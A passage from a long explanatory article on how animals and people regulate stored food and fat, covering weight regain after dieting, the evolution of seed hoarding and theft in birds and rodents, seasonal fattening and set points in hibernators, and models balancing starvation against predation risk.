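For some of the men, eating took much longer to return to normal. Elke Eckert and colleagues interviewed 18 survivors by telephone in 2002, 57 years after the experiment, and published the results in 2018. The Minnesota Daily, the university's student newspaper, reports that the men's weight and eating had fluctuated for between six months and five years. Six had begun to binge after the experiment, and many described habits such as smoking or hoarding. One man said he took about three years to heal his relationship with food, according to the Renfrew Center, an American eating-disorders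 clinic. These accounts rely on memories more than half a century old and leave out half the original volunteers, so they are better evidence that the disturbance outlasted the weight loss than of how much anyone weighed in 1947.

Whether the surplus fades matters for people who diet repeatedly. Jacquet and colleagues cite a review in which at least a third of dieters regained more weight than they had lost, and a Finnish study that followed adults for 6 to 15 years. In the Finnish study, dieters of normal weight were twice as likely as non-dieters of normal weight to gain more than 10 kilograms, but there was no such difference among people who were already overweight. This matches the theory's prediction about lean people, but it could also arise because people who gain weight easily are more likely to diet while still slim.

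For people with obesity, the formula predicts almost no overshoot. Contestants on the television programme *The Biggest Loser* lost a great deal of weight and later regained much of it, with the same proportions of fat and lean tissue in the loss and the regain. Most people who take weight-loss drugs also start with plenty of fat, so if the theory is right, those who stop should drift back towards their old weight without going far past it.

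Jacquet and colleagues also simulated a 70-kilogram person with 10% body fat who diets ten times, each time losing 5 kilograms and regaining it with some extra fat. The first diet leaves an extra 1.5 kilograms. Later gains depend on whether the person keeps dividing weight loss between fat and lean tissue as a lean person does, or starts dividing it as a fatter person does. If the division never changes, every diet adds the same 1.5 kilograms, for a total of about 15. Fat then accumulates without limit, because the fat already there does nothing to slow the next gain. If the division changes with body fat, each gain is smaller than the last, and the total is about 9 kilograms. Jacquet and colleagues say that nobody knows which is correct.

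In both versions, the person keeps all the extra fat until the next diet. The Minnesota men apparently lost theirs within about a year, so a lean person who recovered similarly would get steadily fatter only if each diet began before the extra fat from the last one was gone.

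## Birds and squirrels that store more than they eat, from 1978

Hoarding is an evolutionary puzzle because any animal that finds a hidden seed can eat it, whereas body fat is hard to steal. A squirrel that buries nuts spends time and energy and exposes itself to predators, while a neighbour that buries nothing can dig up the same nuts in January. If the two get equal shares, the neighbour has the advantage, and over many generations hoarding should disappear.

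In 1978 the biologists Malte Andersson and John Krebs worked out that hoarding can evolve when owners are substantially more likely to recover their caches than animals that search without knowing where the food is (summarised in Zwolak, Clement and colleagues, 2021, *Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding*).

### The advantage a hoarder needs

A simple version of the argument compares two members of the same group, one that hoards and one that does not. Let q be the probability that an animal recovers a seed it has hidden, and r the probability that a given other member of the group finds it. Let v be the value of a seed in winter and c what the animal loses by hiding one, in the same units.

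Each seed the hoarder hides brings it qv on average, at a cost of c. The same seed brings the non-hoarder rv at no cost. Both have the same chance of finding seeds that other animals hid, so those seeds make no difference to the comparison. The hoarder does better only if

qv − c > rv, or q − r > c/v.

For hoarding to be worthwhile, the owner's advantage in finding a seed, q − r, must be greater than what the owner gives up to hide it, divided by what the seed will later be worth. If the owner has no advantage, q − r is zero and hoarding is a net loss, however valuable the food is.

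Willow tits, close relatives of the chickadee, usually spend the winter in flocks of four (Brodin, *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, 2025). Suppose such a flock eventually finds every seed, and an owner is four times as likely to find its own seed as each of the other three birds. Then the owner's chance of finding the seed, q, is 4/7, and each other bird's chance, r, is 1/7. Hoarding spreads if the disadvantage of hiding a seed is less than 3/7, or 43%, of the seed's value in winter. If the owner is only twice as likely as each other bird to find the seed, the limit drops to 20%.

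Owners are more likely than other animals to find their own caches, although the size of this advantage varies. Zwolak and colleagues report that in most studies of rodents, owners were two to four times as likely as other animals to find the caches. Birds with a specialised spatial memory do better. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) report in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* that members of the crow family recover between 50 and 99% of what they hide.

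Brodin describes an experiment on marsh tits showing that the advantage came from memory. Each eye of a small songbird connects to the opposite half of the brain. The birds hid sunflower seeds with a plastic cup over one eye. They later found the seeds as well as usual if the cup stayed on the same eye, but did no better than chance if the experimenters moved it to the other eye.

The condition also fits the birds that don't hoard. Great tits and blue tits store nothing, although they belong to the same family as the hoarding tits and face the same winters. They roam over larger areas in loose flocks and eat almost anything, whereas hoarding tits defend a territory all winter. A bird that wanders away from its caches has little chance of recovering them. An uncertain winter food supply alone is therefore not enough to produce hoarding.

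The condition is strict because it compares the hoarder only with its own flock mates. The hoarder also competes with birds in other flocks, which can't reach its seeds, and it does better than they do whenever qv > c. A hard enough winter can make v large enough for this even if q is no higher than r. Smulders (1998), in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, similarly found that hoarders can invade a population of non-hoarders without any special means of finding their caches, as long as winters are very severe.

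Differences in rank within a flock make a recovery advantage for owners necessary again. In *The Effect of Dominance on Food Hoarding*, Brodin, Lundborg and Clark (2001) modelled a dominant bird that can raid a subordinate's caches without being raided in return. In their model, the dominant bird should store nothing and live partly by theft unless owners are more likely than other birds to recover their own caches. Brodin and colleagues knew of no species in which high-ranking animals refrain from storing, and took this as a sign that owners do have an advantage.

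### When every animal steals

Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003), in *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*, surveyed measurements of theft and found that 2 to 30% of caches were lost each day. At such rates, an animal storing for the whole winter is unlikely to recover much of its own food. They argue that small solitary animals with overlapping home ranges can tolerate the losses because the thieves hoard too, so an animal that loses a seed can later steal it back or steal another.

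Suppose each bird in the flock of four hides 100 seeds and is four times as likely as any other bird to find the seeds it hid. Each bird recovers 57 of its own seeds, loses 43 to the others and takes 43 from them, so it ends up with 100. If one bird stops hiding seeds and only steals, it still gets 43 from the other three, but it goes without the 57 it would have recovered. The others end up with 86 each. Cheating is better for the bird only if the disadvantages of hiding 100 seeds outweigh the benefit of recovering 57.

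*Chickadees are selfish group members when it comes to food caching* (2010) reports an experiment in which chickadees moved their caches when a familiar flock mate could watch them, choosing surfaces that faced away from it and were out of its sight. With no observer, they used all the available sites equally. This is evidence against co-operative sharing, but it is compatible with the arithmetic above, because a bird gains by making its own seeds harder to find even when the thefts balance out.

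Zwolak and colleagues add the effect of mast years, when trees over a wide area produce a huge crop together. Their model follows yellow-necked mice in beech forest. Mice starve between mast years, so few are left to steal from caches when the next big crop falls. A mouse in a mast year also has more seeds than it can turn into offspring at once, so it loses little by storing some. In the field data behind the model, mice found 54% of seeds in artificial caches in ordinary years but only 5% in mast years.

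### How theft changes the store an animal needs

How animals store food affects how much of it thieves take. North American red squirrels in Kluane, in Canada's Yukon, pile spruce cones in larders that they defend. Donald and Boutin (2011), in *Intraspecific cache pilferage by larder-hoarding red squirrels (Tamiasciurus hudsonicus)*, marked cones and found that 14% of squirrels stole from others but took only 0.3% of the stored cones. By contrast, Geluso, Longo and colleagues (2022), in *Incomplete recovery of seeds from scatterhoards by granivorous rodents*, found that kangaroo rats emptied or partly emptied 51% of artificial scattered caches in a single night.

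Daly, Jacobs and colleagues (1992) gave nine kangaroo rats dyed food and looked for the dye in the droppings of other animals. Five of the nine had lost a lot of food to thieves. Food first put in a larder near home seemed safer, yet the rats soon moved it to scattered caches. Even the rats that were robbed got at least as much from their caches as any single thief did, so scattering may protect against losing the whole store at once.

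Small daily losses have a large effect over a winter. If an animal loses a fraction d of its remaining caches each day, the share left after t days is (1 − d)^t. At 3% a day, 0.97^100 is 0.048, so 4.8% of caches survive 100 days, and the animal has to store 21 meals now to have one then.

The last column of the table applies this to the earlier example of a bird that lives only on its autumn caches for 150 winter days, at 45 seeds a day.

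| Loss per day | Caches left after 100 days | Meals stored for one meal on day 100 | Seeds needed for the winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 6,750 |
| 1% | 37% | 2.7 | 15,800 |
| 2% | 13% | 7.5 | 44,300 |
| 3% | 4.8% | 21 | 143,000 |

It makes little sense to call a food store excessive without knowing how fast it is lost. For example, a bird with 20,000 hidden seeds might have three times as many as it needs to eat over the winter. But if it loses 2% of the store a day, it runs out after about 113 days, more than a month before the winter ends.

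By the same arithmetic, theft can't explain an arbitrarily large store. At 300 seeds a day, a bird would need well over a year to gather the 143,000 seeds in the last row of the table. A bird that lives mainly on its caches must lose them more slowly than the rate in that row, or steal much of the loss back. Brodin and colleagues note that scatter-hoarding birds with large winter territories normally lose very few caches. The top rows fit those birds better, and a store several times their winter needs would be a real surplus.

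### How much birds and squirrels store

Stored food makes up 70 to 100% of the winter diet of Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, according to Brodin and colleagues. In *Food hoarding*, Brodin (2019) writes that nutcrackers may each store tens of thousands of nuts a year. Willow tits and Siberian tits may hide 50,000 items or more, and stored food makes up 25 to 85% of the willow tit's winter diet. But an item can be an insect or a small seed with much less energy than a sunflower seed, so dividing 50,000 by a chickadee's 45 sunflower seeds a day could overstate how long the food would last.

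The share of stored food in the diet shows how important the caches are, but not how many are left over. *Finding Hidden Caches* (Ehrlich, Dobkin and Wheye, 1988) describes birds that found buried pinyon seeds on about two of every three attempts early in the year, before rodents began to find the caches. This early success rate gives little indication of how many seeds the birds would recover by spring.

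Goulart and colleagues compared collection with need more directly in black-capped chickadees in Alberta. They fitted 50 birds with electronic tags and recorded their visits to eight feeders over six weeks in August and September 2025. The birds made between 11 and 339 visits a day, with a mean of 83. The minimum is 11 because the analysis left out days with 10 visits or fewer. A bird needs an estimated 45 seeds a day on average, and between 33 and 61 depending on the temperature. On more than 65% of the days recorded, a bird made more than 45 visits.

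The researchers did not follow the birds away from the feeders, so they inferred the caching. The inference is reasonable for a chickadee that took 339 seeds in a day, since it takes one seed per visit and can't eat that many. It is less secure for an average bird, which took 83. If that bird ate 45 seeds and hid the other 38 every day for six weeks, it would have about 1,600 stored. Without any theft, they would last 35 days, which does not look excessive for a winter in Alberta. If the bird also ate insects and berries, it would have had more seeds to spare.

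Korean pine seeds are the only winter food of Eurasian red squirrels in northeastern China. Rong, Yang and colleagues counted the squirrels' caches in small plots every October for five years in *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density* (2013). Caches were denser where the trees produced more seeds. In the mast year of 2011, the squirrels concentrated their caches close to the pines, and plots more than 120 metres away had almost none. In the poor year of 2009, most plots 210 metres away had at least one cache.

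Cache density around the nests was higher and uniform in the mast year, which might mean that it had reached a ceiling. There could be a ceiling on density because squirrels need to space their caches apart, since thieves succeed more often where caches are crowded. It would not limit the total stored if the squirrels could spread their caches over a larger area. The plots do not show how many seeds any one squirrel had.

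Extra seeds are useful to the animals that recover them. In *Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel*, squirrels that recovered many cached seeds gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season than those that recovered few. A large store also protects against theft. In *A search game model of the scatter hoarder's problem*, an animal must recover at least a minimum amount of food to survive the winter, even after a thief has stolen as much as it can. Such an animal should aim to store well above the minimum, so it will often have food left over in spring.

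### Day length, hormones and the hoarding season

Chickadees and tits hoard most in late summer and autumn. They hoard less through the winter and almost stop in the breeding season, according to *Seasonal changes in the hippocampal formation of hoarding and non-hoarding tits*. A sudden abundance of pine seeds can bring a second peak in spring.

Day length is one of the signals that drive this cycle. O'Hagan and colleagues report that black-capped chickadees hoard more when days become shorter, whatever the condition of their sex organs, so sex hormones are probably not responsible. The birds may be responding to having less time to feed each day, but the evidence for that is ambiguous.

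Corticosterone, a stress hormone that helps the body draw on its energy reserves, also affects hoarding. When researchers moderately raised its level in mountain chickadees, the birds ate and hoarded more. An unpredictable food supply raises the hormone in this species, but short days do not if food is plentiful, so shorter days must increase hoarding in some other way.

Results for appetite hormones are less consistent. Injections of leptin or the gut hormone ghrelin reduced eating and hoarding in coal tits, but ghrelin had no effect on hoarding in a separate study of black-capped chickadees. These experiments link hoarding to the season and the state of the bird's body, but none tested whether a large store makes a bird hoard less.

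### Coal tits that hoard bitter nuts

O'Hagan and colleagues found their evidence by accident, while training coal tits for an unrelated memory task. The birds got a small piece of peanut for a correct choice and a piece soaked in bitter quinine for a wrong one. The seven birds disliked the bitter pieces, eating only 22% of those they took, compared with 71% of the normal ones. Yet they hoarded 45% of the bitter pieces and only 16% of the normal ones.

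The birds ate most of the normal nuts, so few were left to hide. Of the nuts they did not finish, they hoarded a little under 60% of both the normal and the bitter ones, so they did not prefer to hoard bitter food.

A second experiment used pieces too large for most birds to finish, and the result reversed, with six birds hoarding 66% of the normal nuts and 55% of the bitter ones. They also left 36% of the bitter nuts on the floor, compared with 8% of the normal ones. Half an hour later they were equally likely to retrieve either kind, and they hid two thirds of the retrieved nuts again. In a third experiment, food colouring marked the bitter nuts, and the three birds that had learned the colours took none of them.

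O'Hagan and colleagues call the hoarding "compulsive". The word fits a bird hiding a nut it has just found unpleasant when better nuts are available, but it fits the other results less well. The birds dropped bitter nuts more often than normal ones and refused them altogether when they could recognise them, so their behaviour depended on the value of the food. Hiding a bitter nut may also be worthwhile, since it still contains energy and the bird may have nothing better to eat in February.

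The samples are also small, and the three experiments are not independent because they used the same birds. All the birds were captive and had gone without food for 90 minutes before each session. A cautious reading is that a coal tit with food in its beak needs little encouragement to hide it. The experiments do not show that it would keep hiding food however much it had stored, because in the second and third the birds could take at most 20 pieces per session.

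### Whether a full store stops a hoarder

A larder hoarder can see or feel how much it has. Donald and Boutin removed some squirrels from their territories and found that younger neighbours with smaller stores were more likely to raid the unguarded cones. A squirrel with plenty may have less reason to take more. But young squirrels may steal more for other reasons, such as inexperience, and raiding a neighbour differs from gathering cones from a tree. The hamsters are clearer evidence, because they changed how much they stored when experimenters changed the size of the hoard.

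A scatter hoarder has a harder time keeping track of its total store, although it remembers a good deal about individual caches. Chickadees do not return to caches they have emptied. In an experiment with four jays in each group, jays that found one of two trays robbed stopped hiding food in that tray. Brea and colleagues simulated this experiment.

Brea and colleagues also compared rules for the birds' motivation. Under one rule, caching depended on hunger for each type of food, and under another it depended on how much the bird had recently cached. The second rule fitted one experiment better and two experiments worse. So a jay may sometimes slow down after caching a lot, but the evidence is mixed. It also concerns recent caching in a laboratory rather than the size of a winter store.

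Delgado, Nicholas and colleagues (2014), in *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, gave 23 wild fox squirrels on a Californian campus 15 nuts each, one at a time. The squirrels became more likely to cache a nut as the session went on, perhaps because they had eaten enough. In autumn they cached 99% of the hazelnuts and spent about 21 seconds on each cache, compared with 42 in summer. Delgado and colleagues conclude that squirrels respond to abundance by "caching as much and as quickly as possible". But 15 nuts are a small part of a winter store, so the experiment could not have detected a limit in the hundreds or thousands.

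Access to food seems to limit how much chickadees collect. Goulart and colleagues cite a winter experiment on the same Alberta population, in which researchers cut the number of feeders at each site from two to one. Daily visits per bird fell by half, although the remaining feeder never ran out. If the birds had been collecting towards a fixed number of seeds, they would have made up the difference at the remaining feeder, unless competition there prevented it. The birds ate some of the seeds on the spot, so the number of visits is only indirect evidence about hoarding.

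The mouse model of Zwolak and colleagues shows what storing without a limit would look like. A mouse that gathers G seeds eats up to a threshold T and caches the rest:

seeds cached = G − T, when G is greater than T.

If T is 200, a mouse that gathers 500 seeds caches 300, and one that gathers 5,000 caches 4,800. The rule limits how much a mouse eats but not how much it caches. It is an assumption of the model, but it resembles the behaviour of the fox squirrels and the busiest chickadees.

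Other theory does give a best size for the store. In the model by Brodin and colleagues, h is the number of seeds hidden, h₀ the food that a bird can find in winter without caches, and k the proportion by which hiding one more seed lowers its chance of survival. One more seed also increases the food supply by a proportion of 1/(h₀ + h). Hoarding stops paying when these are equal, which gives

h* = 1/k − h₀.

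If k is 1/40,000, the bird should hide 30,000 items when the wood offers 10,000, and 35,000 when it offers only 5,000. In *Rank-dependent hoarding effort in willow tits (Parus montanus)*, Brodin and Lundborg (2003) tested related predictions in the field and found that the birds hoarded more as conditions got worse.

A willow tit could store close to the best number of seeds without counting them. Natural selection could set how fast it hides seeds and for how many weeks, given day length and weather. Such a bird would store a sensible amount in most years, but it would not replace lost seeds or stop early if its caches were already sufficient.

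Theft can also limit the size of a store, even when nothing limits how much the animal hides. If a bird hides s seeds every day and loses a fraction d of its caches each day, the store stops growing at s/d seeds, when the daily loss equals the daily addition. A chickadee that hides 294 seeds a day, the most that the Alberta figures allow after subtracting 45 for eating, would level off at 9,800 seeds if it lost 3% a day. This is a settling point like the lake's. The bird still hides seeds at the same rate, so its store would grow again if the thieves disappeared.

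## Seasonal fattening and the moving set point, 1970s to the present

An animal that stores energy as body fat carries the store with it, so thieves can't empty it as they can a cache of seeds. Hibernating mammals store fat on a large scale. According to *Why hibernate?*, edible dormice in the Vienna woods weigh an average of 87 grams when they emerge in spring and 154 grams when they enter hibernation in autumn, a gain of 77%. *Energy expenditure and body composition in a hibernator, the alpine marmot* reports a gain of 68% for alpine marmots. In *Seasonal body mass dynamics mediate life‐history trade‐offs in a hibernating mammal*, Allison, Conway and colleagues (2025) analysed 12 years of weights from northern Idaho ground squirrels, which hibernate for eight to ten months of the year. Yearlings and adults weighed 36 to 104% more in mid-July than on 1 May, depending on age and sex.

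Female brown bears in Scandinavia gain 65% in weight before winter, according to *Heart rate during hyperphagia differs between two bear species*. *Denning in brown bears* gives winter weight losses of 40% for females and 18% for males. The two figures for females come from different studies but agree closely, because a bear that gains 65% must lose 39% of its autumn weight to return to its starting weight.

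Many birds fatten before they migrate. The Siberian (or Djungarian) hamster instead gets thinner as winter approaches, so it needs less food.

### Weight cycles with food always available

*Circannual changes in stress and feeding hormones* (2013) reports that seasonal changes in eating and weight occur even in laboratories where food is always available. This suggests that the changes do not simply follow the food supply.

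In *Hypothalamic deiodinase type-3 establishes the period of circannual interval timing in mammals*, Stewart, Liddle and colleagues (2026) moved male Siberian hamsters from long summer days to short winter ones and kept them there. After 12 weeks, the hamsters ate 30% less and weighed 20% less. After 20 weeks, their appetite and weight began to recover, although the days were still short. By week 28, their white winter coats had turned brown again.

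A circannual rhythm is a cycle of about a year that the body generates internally. Some species have a clock that repeats the cycle without any outside cue. The hamsters have an interval timer that short days start and that then runs to its end by itself. In hamsters that stay in long days, the timer never starts, and they keep their summer weight and coat.

### Underfeeding animals at different times of year

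A seasonal timer might control appetite directly, so that an animal eats less in winter however thin it is, or it might change the amount of fat that the body defends. Researchers can tell these apart by making an animal thinner partway through the cycle and then letting it eat freely. *Rheostasis* (Mrosovsky, 1990) brings together the results of such tests on hibernators from 1970 onwards. The animals regulated their weight throughout the cycle, and after a shortage they returned to the weight normal for the date.

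The result is clearest while weight is falling, because an animal's weight before the test is then higher than the normal weight for the date. The Svalbard ptarmigan, a grouse of the high Arctic, is often 30% fat in autumn and gets thinner through the dark winter, even in a cage with plenty of food. In 1985, Mortensen and Blix took food away from captive ptarmigans for about a week in December. When food returned, the birds overate until they reached the normal weight for that point in the winter. In the same kind of test in autumn, the birds defended a higher weight.

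Junglefowl, the wild relatives of domestic chickens, gave a similar result over a few weeks. A hen loses 10 to 15% of her weight while she incubates her eggs. She eats little even when food is within reach of the nest, although biologists used to blame the loss on the "rigors of nesting". Mrosovsky and his colleague Sherry took food away from incubating hens for six days. Afterwards the hens ate more than usual and rose to the weight expected at that stage of incubation. This happened both early and late in incubation, at different weights. If incubation had simply switched off the hens' appetite, they would not have regained the weight.

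In 1963, King underfed white-crowned sparrows at several points during their spring and autumn fattening, and each time they caught up with birds that had eaten freely. They gained weight faster while catching up than in normal fattening, so a sparrow preparing to migrate is not storing fat as fast as it can.

An equation for a moving set point predicts this burst of fast growth:

rate of gain = k × (W*(t) − W)

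Here W is the animal's weight, W*(t) is the defended weight on date t, and k is the strength of the response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defended weight rises by 2 grams a day and k is 0.2 per day. An undisturbed animal gains 2 grams a day and stays 10 grams below the defended weight. If a fast puts it another 30 grams behind, it at first gains 0.2 × 40, or 8 grams a day, and slows to 2 grams a day as it catches up. Without feedback from its weight, it would still gain 2 grams a day after the fast and stay 30 grams lighter than if it had not fasted.

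However, the same equation describes a settling point that moves. In the model Geary sets out, weight levels off at s/h, the push to eat divided by the feedback from weight already gained. If the season changes the push, s/h changes too, and an underfed animal returns to the new value in the same way. The experiments therefore cannot show that the brain compares body weight with a stored target, but they do show that fat gain depends on how much fat the animal already has, which rules out open-ended accumulation during the periods tested.

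These experiments also only made animals thinner, so they do not directly test for an upper limit. The winter decline in fat is indirect evidence of one, because a ptarmigan with unlimited food in December eats too little to maintain the fat it has.

### Rheostasis

Mrosovsky wanted a separate word, rheostasis, for changes in a defended level because physiologists had often mistaken them for failures of homeostasis. He called a change programmed if it occurs at a fixed stage of life or time of year regardless of conditions, and reactive if it responds to something that may never happen, such as an infection that causes fever.

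His usage was deliberately descriptive. He spoke of a changed set point wherever the body behaved as if it had one, and acknowledged that many control theorists would first want evidence about the mechanism. The term rheostasis is therefore useful for collecting cases, but it does not explain them.

Rheostasis also affects hoarding. In 1986, Fantino and Brinnel measured how hoarding varied with body weight in female rats at different stages of the reproductive cycle. Hoarding increased by about the same amount for each gram of weight lost at every stage, but at oestrus, when the rats were fertile, it reached zero at a lower body weight. The rats hoarded less at oestrus because this threshold had fallen.

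### From day length to appetite

*On the value of seasonal mammals for identifying mechanisms* (Ebling, 2014) describes how information about day length reaches the parts of the brain that control weight. The pineal gland releases melatonin at night, so it does so for longer when nights are long. Melatonin acts on the pars tuberalis, a tissue in the stalk of the pituitary gland. In long days, this tissue makes more thyrotropin, a hormone better known for stimulating the thyroid gland. The thyrotropin acts on nearby cells called tanycytes, which line the third ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity in the middle of the brain.

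Tanycytes make two enzymes with opposite effects on thyroid hormone. Deiodinase 2 converts thyroxine into its active form, T3. Deiodinase 3 breaks T3 down and converts thyroxine into an inactive form. Long days favour deiodinase 2 and short days favour deiodinase 3, so the hypothalamus should have more T3 in summer than in winter, even if the level in the blood hardly changes. When researchers infused thyrotropin into the brains of Siberian hamsters in short days, the hamsters gained weight.

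Stewart and colleagues tested the role of deiodinase 3 by damaging its gene in the hypothalamus of hamsters. Treated hamsters lost weight more slowly in short days and regained it sooner, completing the cycle in about 27 weeks instead of 32. The comparison of cycle lengths involved only a handful of animals, but untreated hamsters provided similar evidence. Some of them did not respond to short days and kept their summer weight, and the gene was almost inactive in their hypothalamus.

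The seasonal signal appears to be separate from ordinary hunger. Stewart and colleagues also took food away from some hamsters for 16 hours. This increased the activity of the gene for neuropeptide Y, which stimulates appetite, but had no effect on the gene for somatostatin, which inhibits growth and metabolism. Short days instead increased the activity of the somatostatin gene and left that of the neuropeptide Y gene unchanged. Ebling describes an older experiment that destroyed about 90% of the neurons in the arcuate nucleus, where the best-known hunger and satiety neurons are. The hamsters still changed weight with day length. A moving set point requires separate processes to change the level and to correct departures from it.

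It is less clear how the seasonal signal changes the brain's response to fat. Hamsters produce less leptin as they lose fat in short days. In a rat or mouse, that fall would increase appetite, but the hamsters eat less. One explanation is that their brains become more sensitive to leptin. Suppose appetite is in balance when leptin level times sensitivity equals a fixed value. If sensitivity doubles, half as much leptin is enough, so the animal defends half as much fat.

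Hamsters become more sensitive to leptin in short days and less sensitive in long ones. Marmots and other hibernators stop responding to it for a time while they fatten. Rigano and colleagues (2016) found in *Life in the fat lane* that leptin delivered to the brains of captive brown bears reduced eating in October but not in August. However, getting fat can itself weaken the response to leptin, so a weak response in summer may partly result from fattening.

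Ground squirrels do not fit this pattern. Mohr, Dai Pra and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothalamic hormone deficiency enables physiological anorexia in ground squirrels during hibernation*, studied thirteen-lined ground squirrels, which go five to seven months without food. Every two or three weeks they warm up for about a day. During these warm periods, their leptin levels were slightly higher than in summer, but the arcuate nucleus responded less to leptin. Greater sensitivity to leptin therefore cannot explain why these squirrels do not eat.

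In winter, the squirrels also respond weakly to ghrelin, a stomach hormone that stimulates hunger. In summer, a ghrelin injection raised the amount they ate in two hours from 0.3 to 2.3 grams. During the winter breaks, the increase was only from 0.2 to 0.4 grams, which was not statistically significant. The squirrels had as much ghrelin in their blood as in summer, and the relevant neurons showed no loss of receptors. A squirrel can thus lose half its weight and still not be hungry, because its brain hardly reacts to ghrelin.

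Mohr and colleagues traced part of this change to the thyroid hormone T3. The squirrels' hypothalamus had less than half as much T3 in winter as in summer, though blood levels were the same. Infusing T3 into the hypothalamus raised their daily food intake from 1.6 to 2.5 grams in one winter and from 1.6 to 3.3 grams in another. These increases are small next to the 14 grams a day that squirrels eat in summer, and the infusions produced unnaturally high concentrations. Low T3 probably contributes to the loss of appetite but doesn't fully explain it.

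Wood hypothesizes that tanycytes act as the adjustable control. They can detect nutrients such as glucose and fatty acids, and they have cilia, tiny projections that carry receptors. In hamsters, the number of cilia changes with the season, which might change how strongly the brain responds to the body's fuel supply. Wood notes that nobody yet knows how set points shift.

### How fattening ends

Hibernators can stop fattening while food is still plentiful. Thirteen-lined ground squirrels ate 14 grams a day at the summer peak and 7.6 grams shortly before hibernation, though more food was available. When Mohr and colleagues offered them food during winter breaks from hibernation, they ate only 2.4 grams a day. Captive bears also slow their eating by October, before they hibernate, according to Washington State University.

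Mrosovsky proposed that hibernators refuse food before a long fast because eating interferes with torpor, the cold, inactive state that saves them most of their energy. He argued that squirrels may have to warm up periodically so that their kidneys can clear waste from the blood. Eating would add waste and make the warm periods more frequent. In support, he and Barnes found that withholding food late in the hibernation season made bouts of torpor longer. A hungry animal would also waste energy looking for food that isn't there. Both problems disappear if the defended level of fat falls during the winter, because the animal can then lose weight without becoming hungry.

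Body condition, as well as the date, affects when fattening ends. Allison and colleagues report that nearly all northern Idaho ground squirrels start hibernating before the cold and snow arrive, while seeds, roots and some green plants are still available. Squirrels in good condition start up to a month earlier than those in poor condition. This difference would not be expected if the calendar alone ended fattening, or if squirrels stored as much fat as the food supply allowed.

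This is some of the most direct evidence from wild animals that a larger store makes an animal stop storing sooner. It is observational, though, and the fatter squirrels may have differed in other ways, such as health. Reproduction also affects the timing. Females that raised young began their rapid fattening later than females that did not, and in mid-July they weighed about 8% less.

Squirrels with surplus fat can stay underground longer. Many predators hunt them in summer, but only badgers dig them out during hibernation. Allison and colleagues found that squirrels in better condition before hibernation were more likely to be recaptured the next year. For adult females, the estimated chance rose from 38% for those in the worst condition to 60% for those in the best. Fat beyond what a squirrel needs to survive the winter is therefore still useful, but past some point the squirrel benefits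 more from going into hiding than from continuing to eat.

Migrating birds stop fattening when they leave, and they burn the fat on the journey. King's sparrows could gain weight faster than they normally did, so the speed of fattening does not seem to determine the size of their fat store. The refeeding tests suggest that the rising curve determines it, although they do not show what makes a bird leave on a particular day.

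### Animals that never need their fat

Captivity can remove winter food shortages, migration and the need to search for food. If animals stopped storing fat only because they had to start using it, captive animals should keep each year's fat and add more the next. A dormouse that gained 67 grams every summer and never lost any would weigh more than 400 grams after five years.

Most of the captive animals in these studies lose the weight even with plenty of food. Canvasbacks, which are North American diving ducks, lost weight over winter at about the same rate in a warm room as outdoors, with plenty of food in both. Male polecats with unlimited food lost 25 to 30% of their weight in late winter, while females under the same conditions did not. *Daily torpor in the Djungarian hamster (Phodopus sungorus)* (2026) reports that Siberian hamsters enter daily torpor even when they are warm and have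 unlimited food. They use less energy on a schedule, whether or not there is a shortage.

Bears are more flexible. Dori, Anastasio and colleagues (2024), in *Hibernating or not hibernating?*, followed three brown bears in an Italian zoo that did nothing to encourage hibernation. Keepers planned to provide the same amount of food all year, and cut it only when the bears began leaving more of it uneaten in winter. The bears' body condition improved until September, stayed level until December and was lower by April. This looks like a weaker version of the natural cycle. But the study followed only three bears, and the number of visitors, who threw them peanuts, also varied with the season.

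Other captive bears on regular feeding schedules have shown only slight seasonal changes in weight, and some wild bears on Kodiak Island in Alaska do not den when food is abundant in winter. Food can therefore weaken or interrupt the cycle in bears. However, the captive bears did not accumulate more fat from one year to the next. Similarly, the hamsters that did not respond to short days stayed at their summer weight.

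A different disturbance does make fat keep increasing. Mrosovsky describes a 1984 experiment in which Hallonquist and Brandes damaged the ventromedial hypothalamus of rats, a region involved in controlling weight. The rats gained weight rapidly at first, then more slowly, but never reached a plateau. They kept gaining at a steady rate, faster than undamaged rats.

Hallonquist and Brandes then restricted the rats' food for six weeks, until they weighed no more than the undamaged rats. When they could eat freely again, their weight rose steeply to where it would have been without the restriction. If the earlier slow gain had been a constant daily error, or the fastest gain the rats could manage, they would have regained the weight just as slowly. The defended level had apparently kept climbing while they were underfed. These rats corrected a shortage much as a sparrow does in autumn, but their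 defended level did not come back down, so they got steadily fatter even while regulating their weight.

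## How much fat should an animal carry? The models of 1986 to 2016

Experiments on underfed ptarmigans and sparrows show that birds defend a level of fat, but the experiments do not explain what sets that level. Small birds in winter carry less fat than they could. Vinken (2024) reports in *Energy Management and Foraging Behaviour in Food Hoarding Paridae* that they are also heaviest in midwinter, when food is hardest to find, and that northern birds carry more fat than southern ones even without a richer food supply. If birds stored as much as the food supply allowed, they would be fattest where and when food was plentiful.

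### Two ways to die in winter

Lima (1986), in *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions*, explained a wintering bird's weight as a compromise between the risks of starvation and predation. A fat bird lasts longer when snow, ice or wind cuts off its food, so if starvation were the only danger, a bird should be as fat as possible. But a heavier bird uses more energy, so it has to feed for longer where predators can find it, and it is probably worse at escaping when they attack. With both dangers present, an intermediate amount of fat gives the best chance of surviving the winter.

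Lima simulated this trade-off on a computer and predicted that body weight should be higher where food shortages are harsher or more frequent, and lower where predators are more dangerous or the weather is warmer. It should also be higher where food is abundant, because a bird that finds food quickly can put on each gram with less exposure to predators.

John McNamara and Alasdair Houston modelled the same trade-off in 1990 and agreed with Lima that a bird should be leaner when the danger from predators is greater. Unlike Lima, they found that the best level of fat fell as food became easier to find. Higginson and colleagues, who include McNamara and Houston, attributed the difference to details of the food supply. The trade-off therefore explains why there is a best level of fat, but not whether an animal should be fatter or thinner when food is plentiful.

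### A worked illustration

A simple formula shows how the compromise limits a store. The numbers here are invented. Let x be the amount of fat an animal carries, and let

risk of dying in winter = a·exp(−kx) + cx.

The term a·exp(−kx) is the risk of starving. It equals a for an animal with no fat, and each added unit of fat reduces it by the same proportion, which depends on k. The term cx is the risk from predators, which rises by c with each unit. Adding the two risks is accurate enough when both are small.

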